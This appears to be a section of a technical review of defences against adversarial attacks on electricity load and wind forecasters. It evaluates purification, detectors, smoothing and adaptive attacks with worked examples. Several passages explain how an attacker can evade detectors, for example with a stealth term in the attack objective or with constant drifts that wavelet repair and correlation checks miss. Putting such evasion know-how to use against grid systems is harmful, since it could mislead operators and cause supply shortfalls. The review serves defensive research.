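Adversarial training needs a new attack for every update. With 100 PGD steps, as in the wind experiments, each update takes about 100 times as much gradient computation as in ordinary training. This is practical for an LSTM with 32 units per layer, but full adversarial training of a large pretrained forecaster could take more computation than a utility can provide.

Some forms of adversarial training need less computation, but they have drawbacks. Training with FGSM only about doubles the computation per update, but it left Mądry's image network defenceless against PGD. Anand and Pappas avoided starting from scratch by training a finished model further on batches of 1,000 windows, but this added little robustness in their tests. A utility that uses TimeGPT can't compute the gradients for PGD, so it would have to rely on the developer.

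None of the five studies tries adversarial training on a large pretrained forecaster. This would take a lot of compute because adversarial examples have to be generated repeatedly during training. Whether a short round of further training would protect such a model is untested.

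## Do cleaning, detection and smoothing carry over from images?

Cleaning, detection and smoothing all assume that small changes to the input don't matter, which is true for images. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after slight blurring, so a defence can discard fine detail along with any perturbation hidden in it. A forecast, however, should respond to small real changes in load or weather.

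Smoothing can add a larger error than the perturbation it is meant to remove. Suppose load is 9,000, 9,500 and 9,000 MW in successive hours, and the operator replaces the middle reading with the average of all three in case it contains a perturbation of 100 MW. This lowers the peak to 9,167 MW, an error of 333 MW.

How much the filter removes depends on the pattern in the readings:

| Pattern | Size before averaging | Size after averaging |
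|---|---|---|
| Genuine one-hour peak | 500 MW | 167 MW |
| False amounts alternating between +100 and −100 MW | 100 MW | 33 MW |
| Constant false amount of +100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |

The average works well against jagged perturbations but does nothing against a constant one. It also needs the reading from the following hour, which hasn't arrived when the operator makes the forecast. An average of the latest three readings avoids this but lags, so if load is climbing by 200 MW an hour, the filtered value is 200 MW too low. Steep morning rises already caused shortages in the Swiss simulation.

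The operator could retrain the forecaster on filtered data to correct for the lag. But a forecaster that learns to recover sharp peaks from filtered readings will also recover part of any sharp perturbation.

### Why a label is easier to protect

Suppose load rises by 40 MW for every degree of warming and an attacker can change the temperature reading by 2 °C. A reading of 30 °C could be genuine or an altered reading of 28 °C. The true loads in these two cases differ by 80 MW, but the forecaster receives the same input and gives the same forecast, so it must be wrong by at least 40 MW in one of them, whatever the defence.

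An image classifier doesn't face this conflict, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a slight alteration. A forecaster can avoid it only if other inputs, such as a second thermometer or the temperatures of the previous hours, help to tell the two cases apart. Defences for forecasts therefore depend on how well each input can be inferred from the others.

### Purification with diffusion models

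Purification means cleaning an input before the model uses it. The strongest purifiers for images are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic pictures. The defence works in two steps:

1. Add random noise to the input, enough to drown out the perturbation.
2. Remove the noise in small steps, each of which moves the image towards something that resembles the training data.

The amount of noise is the main setting. Too little leaves part of the perturbation in place, while too much erases the content of the picture, so the model may return a realistic image of something else. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of too much noise with data in two clusters, around 1 and −1. After heavy noise, a point from the first cluster can end up in the second.

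Nguyen's group used more noise than earlier methods, then corrected the result to keep it at a moderate distance from the original image. With this defence, a classifier correctly labelled 44.23 percent of photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 on a scale of 255. This was 2.07 percentage points above the best earlier result they cite. More than half of the attacked photographs were still mislabelled, so purification is only a partial defence for images too.

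Speed is less of an obstacle than it was. The method took 1.08 seconds per photograph on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 47 seconds for an earlier purifier that makes several passes. A delay of about a second would easily be acceptable in hourly load forecasting.

The correction in *NADD* also sets a minimum distance between the purified image and the original, because an image that has hardly changed may still contain the perturbation. This change is harmless if the image still shows the same object. A purifier for load data with the same rule would alter every genuine reading by some minimum amount, which would change the forecast.

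### What a purifier would keep and remove

Normally distributed data make it possible to calculate what purification does. If a pattern in the data has variance $v$ and the purifier adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the best denoiser keeps, on average, this share of the pattern:

$$\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}.$$

The temperatures at the two neighbouring weather stations from earlier have a standard deviation of 8 °C and a correlation of 0.99. Shared warming has a variance of 127.4, and opposite changes have a variance of 0.64. With noise of 2 °C, the purifier keeps 97 percent of any shared warming but only 14 percent of a change that warms one station and cools the other. It therefore mostly removes changes that are implausible as weather, and a false but plausible change passes through almost intact.

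A purifier distorts rare but genuine weather more when it has less data to compare it with. Suppose a purifier with one thermometer has learned that July afternoons average 26 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C. With the same noise of 2 °C, it keeps 80 percent of any departure from the average, so a genuine 36 °C comes out as 34 °C on average. At 40 MW per degree, the forecast is 80 MW too low during a heatwave. The purifier would also only reduce a false 2 °C shift to 1.6 °C.

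Purification suits classifiers of power-system events better than forecasters, because a voltage dip is still a voltage dip after slight denoising. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues cite Cheng and co-authors (2025), who use diffusion models to purify the inputs of such classifiers under real-time limits. How well purification suits a model therefore depends more on whether it predicts a label or a quantity than on whether its inputs are photographs or power data.

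In *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied networks that classify disturbances in voltage signals. They note that these signals have no definite range, whereas pixels lie in a fixed interval such as 0 to 255, so it is hard to set a limit on how much an attack may change them. It is also hard to set the amount of noise in a purifier, because an amount that suits one substation may be far too large for another.

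### Denoisers for wind forecasts

Min's group tried a simpler form of purification on wind forecasts. They used a denoising autoencoder, which compresses the input into fewer numbers and then expands it again. They trained it to turn attacked inputs back into the clean originals and to return clean inputs unchanged.

Min and colleagues trained a denoiser on attacks of increasing strength. It removed most of the error that white-box attacks added, but less than half of what black-box attacks added. Its fully connected layers have linear activations, so together they are equivalent to a single linear layer. The denoiser is therefore a filter that computes each cleaned value as a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, using weights learned in training.

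A linear filter can remove a lot of the error, which suggests that these attacks changed the inputs in ways that real weather rarely does, such as opposite changes at two neighbouring stations. The filter worked less well against black-box attacks partly because perturbations computed on another network have different patterns, which its fixed weights didn't suit.

Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionally constrained adversarial attack and defense in wind power forecasting*, added the comparison with adversarial training that the first study lacked. They used hourly averages from the same wind farm, and the forecaster was again an LSTM. The new attack changed only the 60 input values that most influenced the forecast. At its largest strength, 0.2 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1, it raised the MAPE from 12.02 to 57.91 percent. The new denoiser contained LSTM layers so that it could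 use the order of the readings.

| Forecaster | MAPE on clean data |
|---|---|
| No defence | 12.02% |
| With a denoiser (four versions) | 12.44% to 12.52% |
| Adversarially trained (two versions) | 13.63% and 13.70% |

The denoisers made forecasts on clean data about half a percentage point worse, and adversarial training worsened them by more than three times as much. In the reported white-box and black-box tests, the denoisers also reduced the error under attack more than adversarial training did. Against some weak black-box attacks, adversarial training even made the forecasts worse.

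This comparison is weak evidence against adversarial training. The researchers trained each version on attacks of a single strength and direction, although an operator would need protection against attacks that raise the forecast and attacks that lower it. The attacker also knew the forecaster but did not account for the denoiser. If the researchers computed new attacks on the adversarially trained forecasters, they tested them harder than the denoisers. If they reused the old perturbations, they tested neither defence against a proper white-box attack.

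The paper states that traditional defences may not work directly on power data, because of complex features, varied attacks and strong correlation over time. Yet its own defence had already been used in image recognition, and the paper cites its use in image segmentation (labelling each part of a picture) as an inspiration. The results are modest evidence that this defence carries over when it uses a network suited to time series.

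### Detectors and ordinary change

A detector raises an alarm when an input appears to have been attacked, but does not repair it. One common type is an autoencoder trained on normal data. It reproduces inputs that resemble this data more accurately than those that don't, so a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm. Another type uses the arrangement of inputs inside the network. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of an input measures how quickly the number of neighbouring examples grows with distance from it, and adversarial examples often have unusual values.

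Both types detect what is unusual, and electricity systems produce unusual data without any attack:

- **Heatwaves.** Temperature and load both go beyond the values in the training data, and the relationship between them may change once most air conditioners are already running.
- **Holidays.** A Thursday can have the load curve of a Sunday.
- **New solar capacity.** Panels on customers' roofs reduce the load that substations measure at midday. A detector trained before their installation may raise an alarm every sunny noon.

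Photographs of cats rarely pose this problem, because cats look the same from year to year. Retraining the detector on recent data would adapt it to the new solar panels. But if an attacker has been slowly raising the load readings, the retrained detector will also treat those false readings as normal.

A detector that wrongly flags only 1 percent of genuine hours still raises about 88 false alarms a year. If it also caught every hour of one 24-hour attack that year, nearly four fifths of its alarms would be false. Many of the false alarms would come during heatwaves or holidays, when operators are busiest.

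The response to an alarm can also do damage. If the operator replaces every suspicious temperature with the historical average, a false alarm during a heatwave does the same harm as Xu and Teng's attacker did by blocking the temperature feed. An attacker could also trigger the alarm on purpose.

A generic detector can be weak. Kirman Tokgoz's group report that an LID detector's F1 scores for FGSM attacks were between 0.17 and 0.22 on one dataset and between 0.20 and 0.23 on the other, where a perfect detector would score 1. If the detector faced attacks in about 10 percent of the minutes, as the forecaster did, raising an alarm every minute would have scored 0.18.

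The detector's worst score was 0.018, against an iterative attack with momentum. The researchers attribute the low scores to false alarms, saying the detector caught a large fraction of the attacks but flagged many clean inputs. This can't explain the worst score, because when 10 percent of the minutes are attacked, a detector that scores 0.018 must have missed at least nine tenths of the attacked minutes, even if it flagged every clean one.

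The same detector scored almost 0.6 against a similar attack that was timed without regard to the forecaster's uncertainty. So it can recognise some perturbations, but its performance varies greatly depending on when they occur.

### Attackers who plan around a detector

Unlike the household tests, *Dual-Objective Adversarial Attack on Wind Power Forecasting* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who uses information about the detector. The detector is a graph autoencoder. It links data from neighbouring time periods in a graph, compresses and reconstructs them, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of attack. It can therefore use correlations over time, which a detector that checks single readings would ignore.

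The attacker changes the weather inputs with PGD, but the objective now has two parts. In simplified form, it is

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\;-\;\lambda\,R(x+\delta),$$

where $R$ is the detector's reconstruction error and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. With $\lambda = 0$, the attack ignores the detector. A larger $\lambda$ gives up some forecast error to look more normal. Liang and colleagues report that adjusting this coefficient gave a favourable balance between damage and stealth, so a detector that works against an unsuspecting attacker may work much less well against one who has a copy of it.

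The two-hour example forecaster shows what such an attacker gives up. Suppose the detector checks only the rise in load between the two readings, and the attacker's objective falls by $\lambda$ MW for each megawatt of change in that rise. With $\lambda$ below 0.4, the best attack still lowers the older reading by 100 MW and raises the newer one by 100 MW, which moves the forecast by 170 MW. With $\lambda$ above 0.4, the best attack raises both readings by 100 MW. The rise between them doesn't change, so the detector can't flag the attack, but the forecast moves by only 90 MW.

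The detector in this example nearly halves the damage without ever raising an alarm, so a detector can be worth having even if a careful attacker always evades it. The largest error an attacker can cause without triggering an alarm is a better measure of a detector's value than the share of known attacks it catches. Anand and Pappas evaluated their alarm threshold this way, and their attacker still more than doubled the forecast error.

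### The guarantee that smoothing gives a label

Randomised smoothing averages a model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. Unlike the other defences in this section, it has a provable guarantee of robustness to sufficiently small changes in the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed it for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, classifies the noisy picture, and repeats this many times. The most frequent label wins. If the winning label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, no perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below

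$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the winner. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.84 into about 1 and 0.98 into about 2.

Suppose that 90 percent of the noisy copies of a photograph get the label "cat", 10 percent get "dog", and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The certified radius is then 0.64. The proof works because the classifier has a margin. An attack can reduce the share of "cat" from 90 to 60 percent without changing the predicted label, since "cat" is still the most common.

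The guarantee is much weaker when an attacker changes many pixels at once. A small colour photograph of the kind Mądry's group used has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker changes all of them by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 covers changes of only about 3 on the scale from 0 to 255, while the standard attack on these photographs allows changes of up to 8. Dense perturbations of that size therefore exceed such guarantees for images too, although the classifier may still give the right label.

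### The same guarantee for a forecast

To apply the result to a forecaster, first scale its output so that it always lies between 0 and 1. Let $g(x)$ be the average forecast over noisy copies of the input $x$. Then

$$\Big|\Phi^{-1}\big(g(x+\delta)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(g(x)\big)\Big| \;\le\; \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the forecaster reads 168 hourly loads, the clean forecast is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The attacker can change each altered reading by 0.1. The table shows how high the forecast could go without breaking the guarantee. In the last column, 0 stands for 6,500 MW and 1 for 9,500 MW, the range of the Swiss load.

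| Readings altered | $L_2$ norm of the change | Upper limit on the forecast | In megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 8,238 |
| 24 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 9,009 |
| 168 | 1.30 | 0.995 | 9,486 |

If the attacker alters the whole week, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Even if the attacker alters only one reading, the guarantee allows an error of up to 238 MW, about as large as the whole reserve in the Swiss model. The true effect of an attack may be much smaller, but the proof doesn't show that.

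More noise would tighten the limits, but $\sigma = 0.5$ is already large. If the inputs use the same scale as the output, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 1,500 MW to every reading. This would hide most of the difference between day and night in any single reading, so the forecaster would have to average over many days to recover it.

A forecast also has no margin to absorb changes in the smoothed output. If the share of noisy copies of an image classified as "cat" drops from 90 to 60 percent, the label is still correct, but if a smoothed forecast moves from 0.5 to 0.58, the whole change can become error. This margin is the clearest example of something essential that an image defence loses when applied to forecasts.

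Smoothing doesn't change the forecast of a linear forecaster. The noise averages to zero, so the average forecast over noisy copies of the input equals the original forecast, and an attack on the two-hour example still moves it by 170 MW. Smoothing helps only where the forecaster reacts sharply to small changes, because it averages a steep local jump with the flatter areas around it.

### Smoothing in forecasting tests

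Yoon and co-authors applied randomised smoothing to forecasters of a single series in 2022. As *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* describes it, their guarantee holds only in the limit of vanishingly small perturbations. Its own theorem covers perturbations of any size and forecasters that predict $d$ series at once. It compares the probability that the forecast stays below any set of values $r$, before the attack, $G(r)$, and after it, $G_\delta(r)$:

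$$\sup_r\,\big|G(r) - G_\delta(r)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_F.$$

Here $\|\delta\|_F$ is the $L_2$ norm over all series and time steps. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem's bound is trivial once the right-hand side reaches 1.

The attacks in the experiments were far beyond that point, since they could change a reading by up to half of the largest past value. If an attacker changed every reading by that maximum in the 96-hour window of one series out of ten, $\sigma$ would have to be more than 15 times the largest past value before the theorem ruled out anything. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ makes the theorem's limit looser than necessary. For any fixed $r$, the smoothed probability lies between 0 and 1, so the limit in the previous section applies to it directly. For small perturbations of ten series, that limit is about eight times tighter than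 the theorem's.

The theorem also assumes noise of the same size on every input, but in the experiments the researchers added noise in proportion to each reading. This makes sense for customers of very different sizes, but the theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the smoothed forecasters they tested.

The network was trained on noisy data both with and without smoothing, which isolates the effect of the averaging. The table gives the weighted quantile loss for the electricity customers under the deterministic attack.

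| Series altered | No defence | Noisy training | Noisy training and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.295 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.366 | 0.376 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| 7 | 0.669 | 0.708 | 0.707 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

Training with noise clearly made forecasts from unaltered data more accurate. Smoothing then changed the loss by at most 5 percent, sometimes increasing it. When the attack altered seven or nine series, the smoothed forecaster did slightly worse than the undefended one. In four of the five cases, the attack also added more loss to the smoothed forecaster than to the undefended one, so most of the smoothed forecaster's advantage came from its better general accuracy.

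Results under the probabilistic attack were erratic. With one altered series, smoothing raised the loss from 0.436 to 0.594, but with three it lowered the loss from 0.725 to 0.458. Test results varied widely in this study, so single figures like these are weak evidence.

On the traffic data, smoothing reduced the loss under the strongest deterministic attack from 0.464 to 0.424, while a form of adversarial training reduced it to 0.197. Neither theory nor these tests therefore give much support for smoothing as a defence for forecasters.

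### Adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. If a purifier $D$ cleans the input first, the attacker treats the purifier and forecaster as one model and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that most degrades the forecast $f(D(x+\delta))$.

Nguyen's group describe two standard methods that image researchers use against defences that make it hard to get a useful gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the defence contains a step without a usable gradient, the attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

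In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied mainly on making gradients hard to compute, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

In the earlier example of two weather stations, the load forecaster had coefficients of +60 and −20 MW per degree, so an attacker with a limit of 2 °C did the most damage by warming one reading and cooling the other. The purifier described above keeps only 14 percent of such opposite changes but 97 percent of warming shared by both stations, so testing it only against the original attack would make it look better than it is.

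| Attack | Without purifier | With purifier |
|---|---|---|
| One station warmer, the other cooler | +160 MW | +22 MW |
| Both stations warmer | +80 MW | +78 MW |

A test that reused the original attack would suggest that the purifier removes 86 percent of the damage. An adaptive attacker would warm both stations instead, and the purifier would then reduce the worst damage only from 160 to 78 MW, or by about half.

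Few defences for forecasters have faced this test:

| Defence | Study | Did the attack take the defence into account? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Heinrich and colleagues | Yes, PGD used the trained network's gradients |
| Alarm threshold | Anand and Pappas | Yes, the attack had to stay below it |
| Graph autoencoder | Liang and colleagues | Yes, its reconstruction error was part of the objective |
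| LID detector | Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues | No, the attack used only the forecaster |
| Denoising autoencoders | Min and colleagues, in the first and second study | No, the attack used only the forecaster or a substitute |
| Randomised smoothing | *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* | Not in the published attack algorithm, which has no step for the added noise |

The denoisers have the best figures of any cleaning method here, but an adaptive attack could also reduce their protection the most. Both are differentiable networks, so an attacker who knows the denoiser can compute gradients through it without either of the special tools. For the linear denoiser, this takes one extra matrix multiplication. Min's group could run such an attack with their existing momentum method, which would show how much of the reported protection remains.

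## How do defences designed for grid forecasts work?

A grid operator has information that the defender of an image classifier usually lacks. The operator knows how the same customers behaved in similar weeks, can check whether earlier readings predict later ones, and can consult a second weather service. The defences in this section mostly rely on this information, and several leave the forecaster unchanged.

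### Testing the forecaster on past readings

Shi and colleagues designed a defence for utilities that use a pretrained forecaster and can't retrain it. A detector examines each window of 256 hourly readings, and a repair step cleans the windows that the detector rejects.

The detector can't compare the forecast with the actual load, because those hours are still to come. Instead, it splits the window in two, has the forecaster predict the later part from the earlier part, and compares this test forecast with the readings. If an attacker has altered the window, the two parts may fit together badly. The detector works in four steps:

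1. The forecaster makes its normal forecast from the whole window and the test forecast from the earlier part.
2. Six small models, called specialists, each estimate the probability of an attack from one kind of evidence. The evidence consists of the date and time, statistics of the normal forecast, the same statistics of the test forecast, measures of randomness, the errors of the test forecast, and a score from an extra layer attached to the forecaster.
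3. If the score from the extra layer is 0.5 or more, the system smooths the window and scores it again. If the score is still that high, the system also scores the odd and even readings separately.
4. A coordinator, which is another small network, combines the six probabilities with the number of extra checks and accepts or rejects the window.

The researchers trained the specialists and the coordinator together by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out decisions and learns from a reward. The reward here is

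$$r = w_1 G - w_2 M - w_3 F - w_4 T,$$

where $G$ is the forecast error avoided, $M$ penalises a missed attack, $F$ a false alarm and $T$ the time spent on extra checks. Training requires windows labelled as clean or attacked, but the finished detector works without labels.

### Repairing a window with wavelets

A wavelet transform splits a series into a slow trend and faster changes at several time scales. The simplest version replaces two neighbouring readings with their average and half their difference. For loads of 8,000 and 8,200 MW, these are 8,100 and 100 MW. The repair keeps the average but shrinks each half-difference $d$ towards zero by a threshold $\lambda$:

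$$d \;\to\; \text{sign}(d)\,\max(|d|-\lambda,\,0).$$

Shi's group repeats this at four time scales. To choose the thresholds, the system searches up to 10,000 clean windows from the same customer for the one most similar to the rejected window. It then picks the thresholds that bring the repaired window as close as possible to this reference. The reference never replaces the live data, because that would repeat an old load pattern without accounting for today's weather.

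If even the best reference is too different, the system skips the repair and uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that load will repeat its recent values.

The two-hour example forecaster shows what this repair can and can't remove. Suppose the reference happens to match the clean readings exactly.

| Readings (MW) | Average | Half-difference | Best threshold | Repaired readings | Forecast after repair |
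|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 8,000 and 8,200 | 8,100 | 100 | 0 | 8,000 and 8,200 | 8,260 |
| Opposite changes: 7,900 and 8,300 | 8,100 | 200 | 100 | 8,000 and 8,200 | 8,260 |
| Same change: 8,100 and 8,300 | 8,200 | 100 | 0 | 8,100 and 8,300 | 8,350 |

The repair removes the opposite changes completely but leaves the constant shift of 100 MW. With four time scales, the slow trend it preserves consists roughly of 16-hour averages, so a false drift over several days would remain almost unchanged.

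### How well detection works

Shi and colleagues tested the detector on electricity data from US regions, Romania and individual customers. They attacked each dataset with DGA, the two-query attack on pretrained forecasters, and with GenIAS, a tool originally built to generate realistic anomalies, not to mislead a forecaster. The best version of the detector had an F1 score above 0.91 in all six tests, but the other versions were less consistent.

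| Detector | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM, trained with GRPO | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Time-LLM, trained with PPO | 0.778 | 0.990 |
| TimesFM, trained with GRPO | 0.778 | 0.992 |
| TimesFM, trained with PPO | 0.787 | 0.986 |
| TimeGPT's built-in anomaly detector | 0.154 | 0.316 |

Half of the test windows were attacked, so a useless detector that rejected every window would score 0.667. A score of 0.778 is not far above that, and TimeGPT's built-in detector, the only outside baseline in this test, scored below 0.667.

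Reinforcement learning adds little to the performance. An ordinary supervised network given the same kinds of evidence had an F1 score of 0.951, compared with 0.965 for the best reinforcement learning version. A simple majority vote among the specialists scored 0.875.

The best version falsely rejected 2.2 percent of clean windows. At that rate, an operator would get about eight false alarms a year from checking one day-ahead forecast a day, or about 193 from checking every hour. The true rate may be higher, since the reported precision and recall imply about 3 percent if half the windows were attacked.

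The system took 7.95 milliseconds on average to detect an attack and repair the damage, and 14.50 at worst. The researchers compare this with a 16-millisecond limit from a standard for substation messages. That limit includes transmission time, so the slowest case leaves only 1.5 milliseconds to send the message. For day-ahead forecasts, a delay of several minutes would do no harm.

### Does the repair restore the forecast?

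Repair cut the error in the inputs by up to 83 percent. Shi's group measured this error by dividing the squared changes to the readings by the clean window's squared variation around its average. Replacing every reading with the window's average would give an error of 1. The table shows the errors before and after repair, with forecast errors measured against the forecast from clean inputs.

| Data and attack | Inputs | TimesFM forecast | Time-LLM forecast |
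|---|---|---|---|
| US regions, DGA | 2.42 → 1.58 | 0.66 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.42 |
| US regions, GenIAS | 11.54 → 1.92 | 1.28 → 1.00 | 10.42 → 1.14 |
| Romania, DGA | 2.52 → 1.64 | 0.52 → 0.47 | 1.19 → 0.72 |
| Romania, GenIAS | 9.52 → 1.77 | 1.11 → 0.96 | 5.42 → 0.63 |

Even after repair, the inputs had a larger error than a flat line at the correct average would have had. Under DGA, repair improved the TimesFM forecasts by only about 10 percent on these two datasets. The results for individual customers are hard to interpret. Their input error under DGA was 519,363 before repair and 203,884 afterwards, probably because some customers' load hardly varied, which inflates the measure.

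The attacks also made large changes to the readings. An error of 2.42 means that a typical reading changed by about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the window, or almost 1,100 MW if load has a standard deviation of 700 MW. Smaller changes would be harder to detect.

Repair can also make a forecast worse. In a separate comparison, it increased the forecast error by more than 1 percent in 2.1 percent of repaired windows, while a standard smoothing filter did so in 12.7 percent. During rare events, the share for repair rose to 9.7 percent, and the system found a suitable reference for only 55 percent of the rejected windows. Repair is therefore least reliable in the unusual conditions that also cause false alarms, such as heatwaves. Shi and colleagues don't report the error of the persistence forecast, so it is unclear whether repairing a window is better than discarding it.

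The threat model assumes an attacker who knows the defence but not its settings, but neither attack in the tests used this knowledge. An attacker who used it could add a slow drift, which the repair preserves, and try to keep the drift consistent across both parts of the window so that the test forecast still looks accurate. Hiding the thresholds does little to prevent this, because no choice of thresholds removes a change in the slow trend.

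### Auditing the equipment logs

The same system includes a language-model agent that searches equipment logs for signs of a break-in. The agent must cite a timestamp, device and log line for each suspected attack. A program discards any report whose citation doesn't match the log, and a person decides what to do about the rest.

In a simulated grid, the agent found 14 of 18 attacks (78 percent), with five false alarms in 30 days. Fixed rules found 11, with eight false alarms. With only 18 attacks, the agent's true detection rate could plausibly be from about 50 to 90 percent. The attacks most similar to an attack on a forecast were the four that manipulated measurements to mislead the control centre, and the agent found only two of them. It found all seven attacks that sent malicious commands to equipment.

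### Comparing forecasts from shortened inputs

The detector by Ma and colleagues needs no examples of attacks. Pretrained forecasters accept windows of different lengths, so the detector can shorten a window by keeping every second, third or fourth reading. Varying the starting point gives two, three or four shortened versions respectively. If the data are genuine, these versions should lead to similar forecasts. A perturbation computed for the full window depends on the combined effect of its parts, so it may change the forecast from each shortened version differently.

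The system measures how similar the forecasts are, usually by their correlation, and raises an alarm if the similarity falls below a threshold. The operator sets the threshold using clean data, so that about 1 percent of clean windows trigger an alarm.

Ma's group tested the method with TimeGPT, Time-LLM and TimesFM on three datasets. It missed 0 to 8.7 percent of attacks and falsely rejected 0 to 7.2 percent of clean windows. Some of this variation is chance, because each test used only about 70 to 130 clean windows.

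The detector also worked against attackers who knew the parameters of TimesFM. PGD raised the mean absolute error from 0.257 to 0.665, but only 1 percent of the attacked windows escaped detection. About 30 percent of the missed attacks that the researchers examined did no harm. Others did a lot of harm, including one that tripled the error from 0.406 to 1.245.

The method misses changes that affect all the shortened versions equally. Suppose that raising every reading by 100 MW also raises the forecast by 100 MW. The table shows how two attacks would change the forecasts from the odd and even readings.

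| False amounts | Odd readings | Even readings | Correlation | Distance between forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating +100 and −100 MW | +100 MW | −100 MW | unchanged | up to 200 MW larger |
| Constant +100 MW | +100 MW | +100 MW | unchanged | unchanged |

Correlation ignores the level of a forecast, so it misses both attacks. A distance measure would catch the alternating one. In one test, distance measures missed 1.0 percent of attacks, compared with 6.8 percent for correlation. But neither can detect a constant shift, which wavelet repair also leaves in place.

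Ma and colleagues argue that the detector is hard to evade because it makes random choices when shortening the windows. They also tested it against what they call an adaptive attack, which changed only 40 percent of the readings. The detector missed 1.0 percent of these attacks, compared with 1.9 percent of ordinary ones. The attack made no use of the detector, so the test was weak. A real adaptive attack would maximise the forecast error while keeping the forecasts from the shortened windows similar, averaged over the possible ways to shorten them.

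### Training for missing inputs

Xu and Teng defended their load forecaster against blocked weather feeds by training it on the worst gaps an attacker could create. For each training example, a solver finds the combination of blocked inputs that raises the forecast most, and the one that lowers it most. If $z_n^{\text{up}}$ and $z_n^{\text{down}}$ are the resulting inputs after the operator has filled the gaps, training minimises

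$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\big(y_n-f(x_n)\big)^2+\big(y_n-f(z_n^{\text{up}})\big)^2+\big(y_n-f(z_n^{\text{down}})\big)^2\Big].$$

The clean example keeps the forecaster accurate when all the data arrive. The solver must find new gaps whenever the parameters change. On parallel processors, this took 1.7 minutes per pass through the data, or about four hours for 150 passes.

After this training, blocking inputs generally moved the forecast less than half as far as before. The error on clean data rose from 6.07 percent to 6.95 percent if the operator filled gaps with zeros, or 6.88 percent with historical averages. Training on zeros gave better protection even when the operator later used averages, probably because zeros are usually further from the true values and so make the training harder.

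The error on clean data rose by 0.88 percentage points, or about a seventh. At a load of 8,000 MW, that adds about 70 MW of error in a typical hour, whether or not anyone attacks. The measure of success is also too generous, because a model that ignored the weather would forecast poorly, yet its forecasts would not change under attack. Filling gaps from a second weather service might give similar protection without the loss of accuracy, but the paper did not test this.

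### Averaging many plausible forecasters

Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over many sets of parameters that fit the data well, rather than the single set that ordinary training produces. The forecast is an average over networks drawn from that distribution. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2022) applied this method to load forecasts in *Robust Load Forecasting towards Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Learning*, using an approximation that makes training faster. They report greater robustness than four other robust forecasting methods, with no loss of accuracy on clean data.

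The two neighbouring weather stations from earlier show why averaging can help. Past data show that load rises by 40 MW when both stations are 1 °C warmer, but contain little information about what happens when their temperatures differ. One network might therefore learn effects of +60 and −20 MW per degree, and another −20 and +60 MW, and both would fit the data. An attacker who can change each temperature by 2 °C can raise either network's forecast by up to 160 MW. The average of the two networks has effects of +20 and +20 MW per degree, so the same attacker can raise its forecast by at most 80 MW.

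Disagreements between the two stations cancel out, but the forecast still responds to real warming, so an attacker who makes both stations look 2 °C warmer still adds 80 MW to the forecast.

General theory supports this. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) proves that, with enough data, the gradients an attacker would use average to zero across the networks a Bayesian model combines. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains that the gradients cancel because, among very wide networks with no training error, each has a counterpart with the same error and the opposite gradient in directions where real data don't vary.

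A load forecaster never has zero error, because demand is partly random. The theoretical protection from Bayesian training also applies to unrealistic inputs, whereas a false but plausible warm day differs from the true data in a way that real days differ from each other. Bayesian training should therefore help most against the physically unrealistic perturbations that image attacks tend to produce.

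### Measures outside the model

Retraining and detection both work on the data as they arrive. An operator can also make the data harder to falsify or limit the damage from a bad forecast.

| Measure | Evidence against attacks on forecasters |
|---|---|
| Independent weather sources | Reasoned, not tested |
| Authenticated data | Reasoned, not tested |
| Physical consistency checks | Mixed results for classifiers, no clear test for forecasters |
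| Simple fallback forecast | Tested against random changes, not optimised attacks |
| Reserves sized for forecast error | Reasoned, not tested against an attack |

Suppose three weather services predict 29.6, 30.0 and 30.4 °C, and the operator uses the middle value. If an attacker raises the second forecast by 2.2 °C, the middle value rises by only 0.4 °C, to 30.4 °C. If the grid forecast changes by 40 MW per degree, the resulting error is 16 MW, compared with 88 MW if the operator had used the second service alone. Using the middle value works only if the services are independent. Most start from many of the same satellite observations, so an attacker who falsifies those could shift all three predictions.

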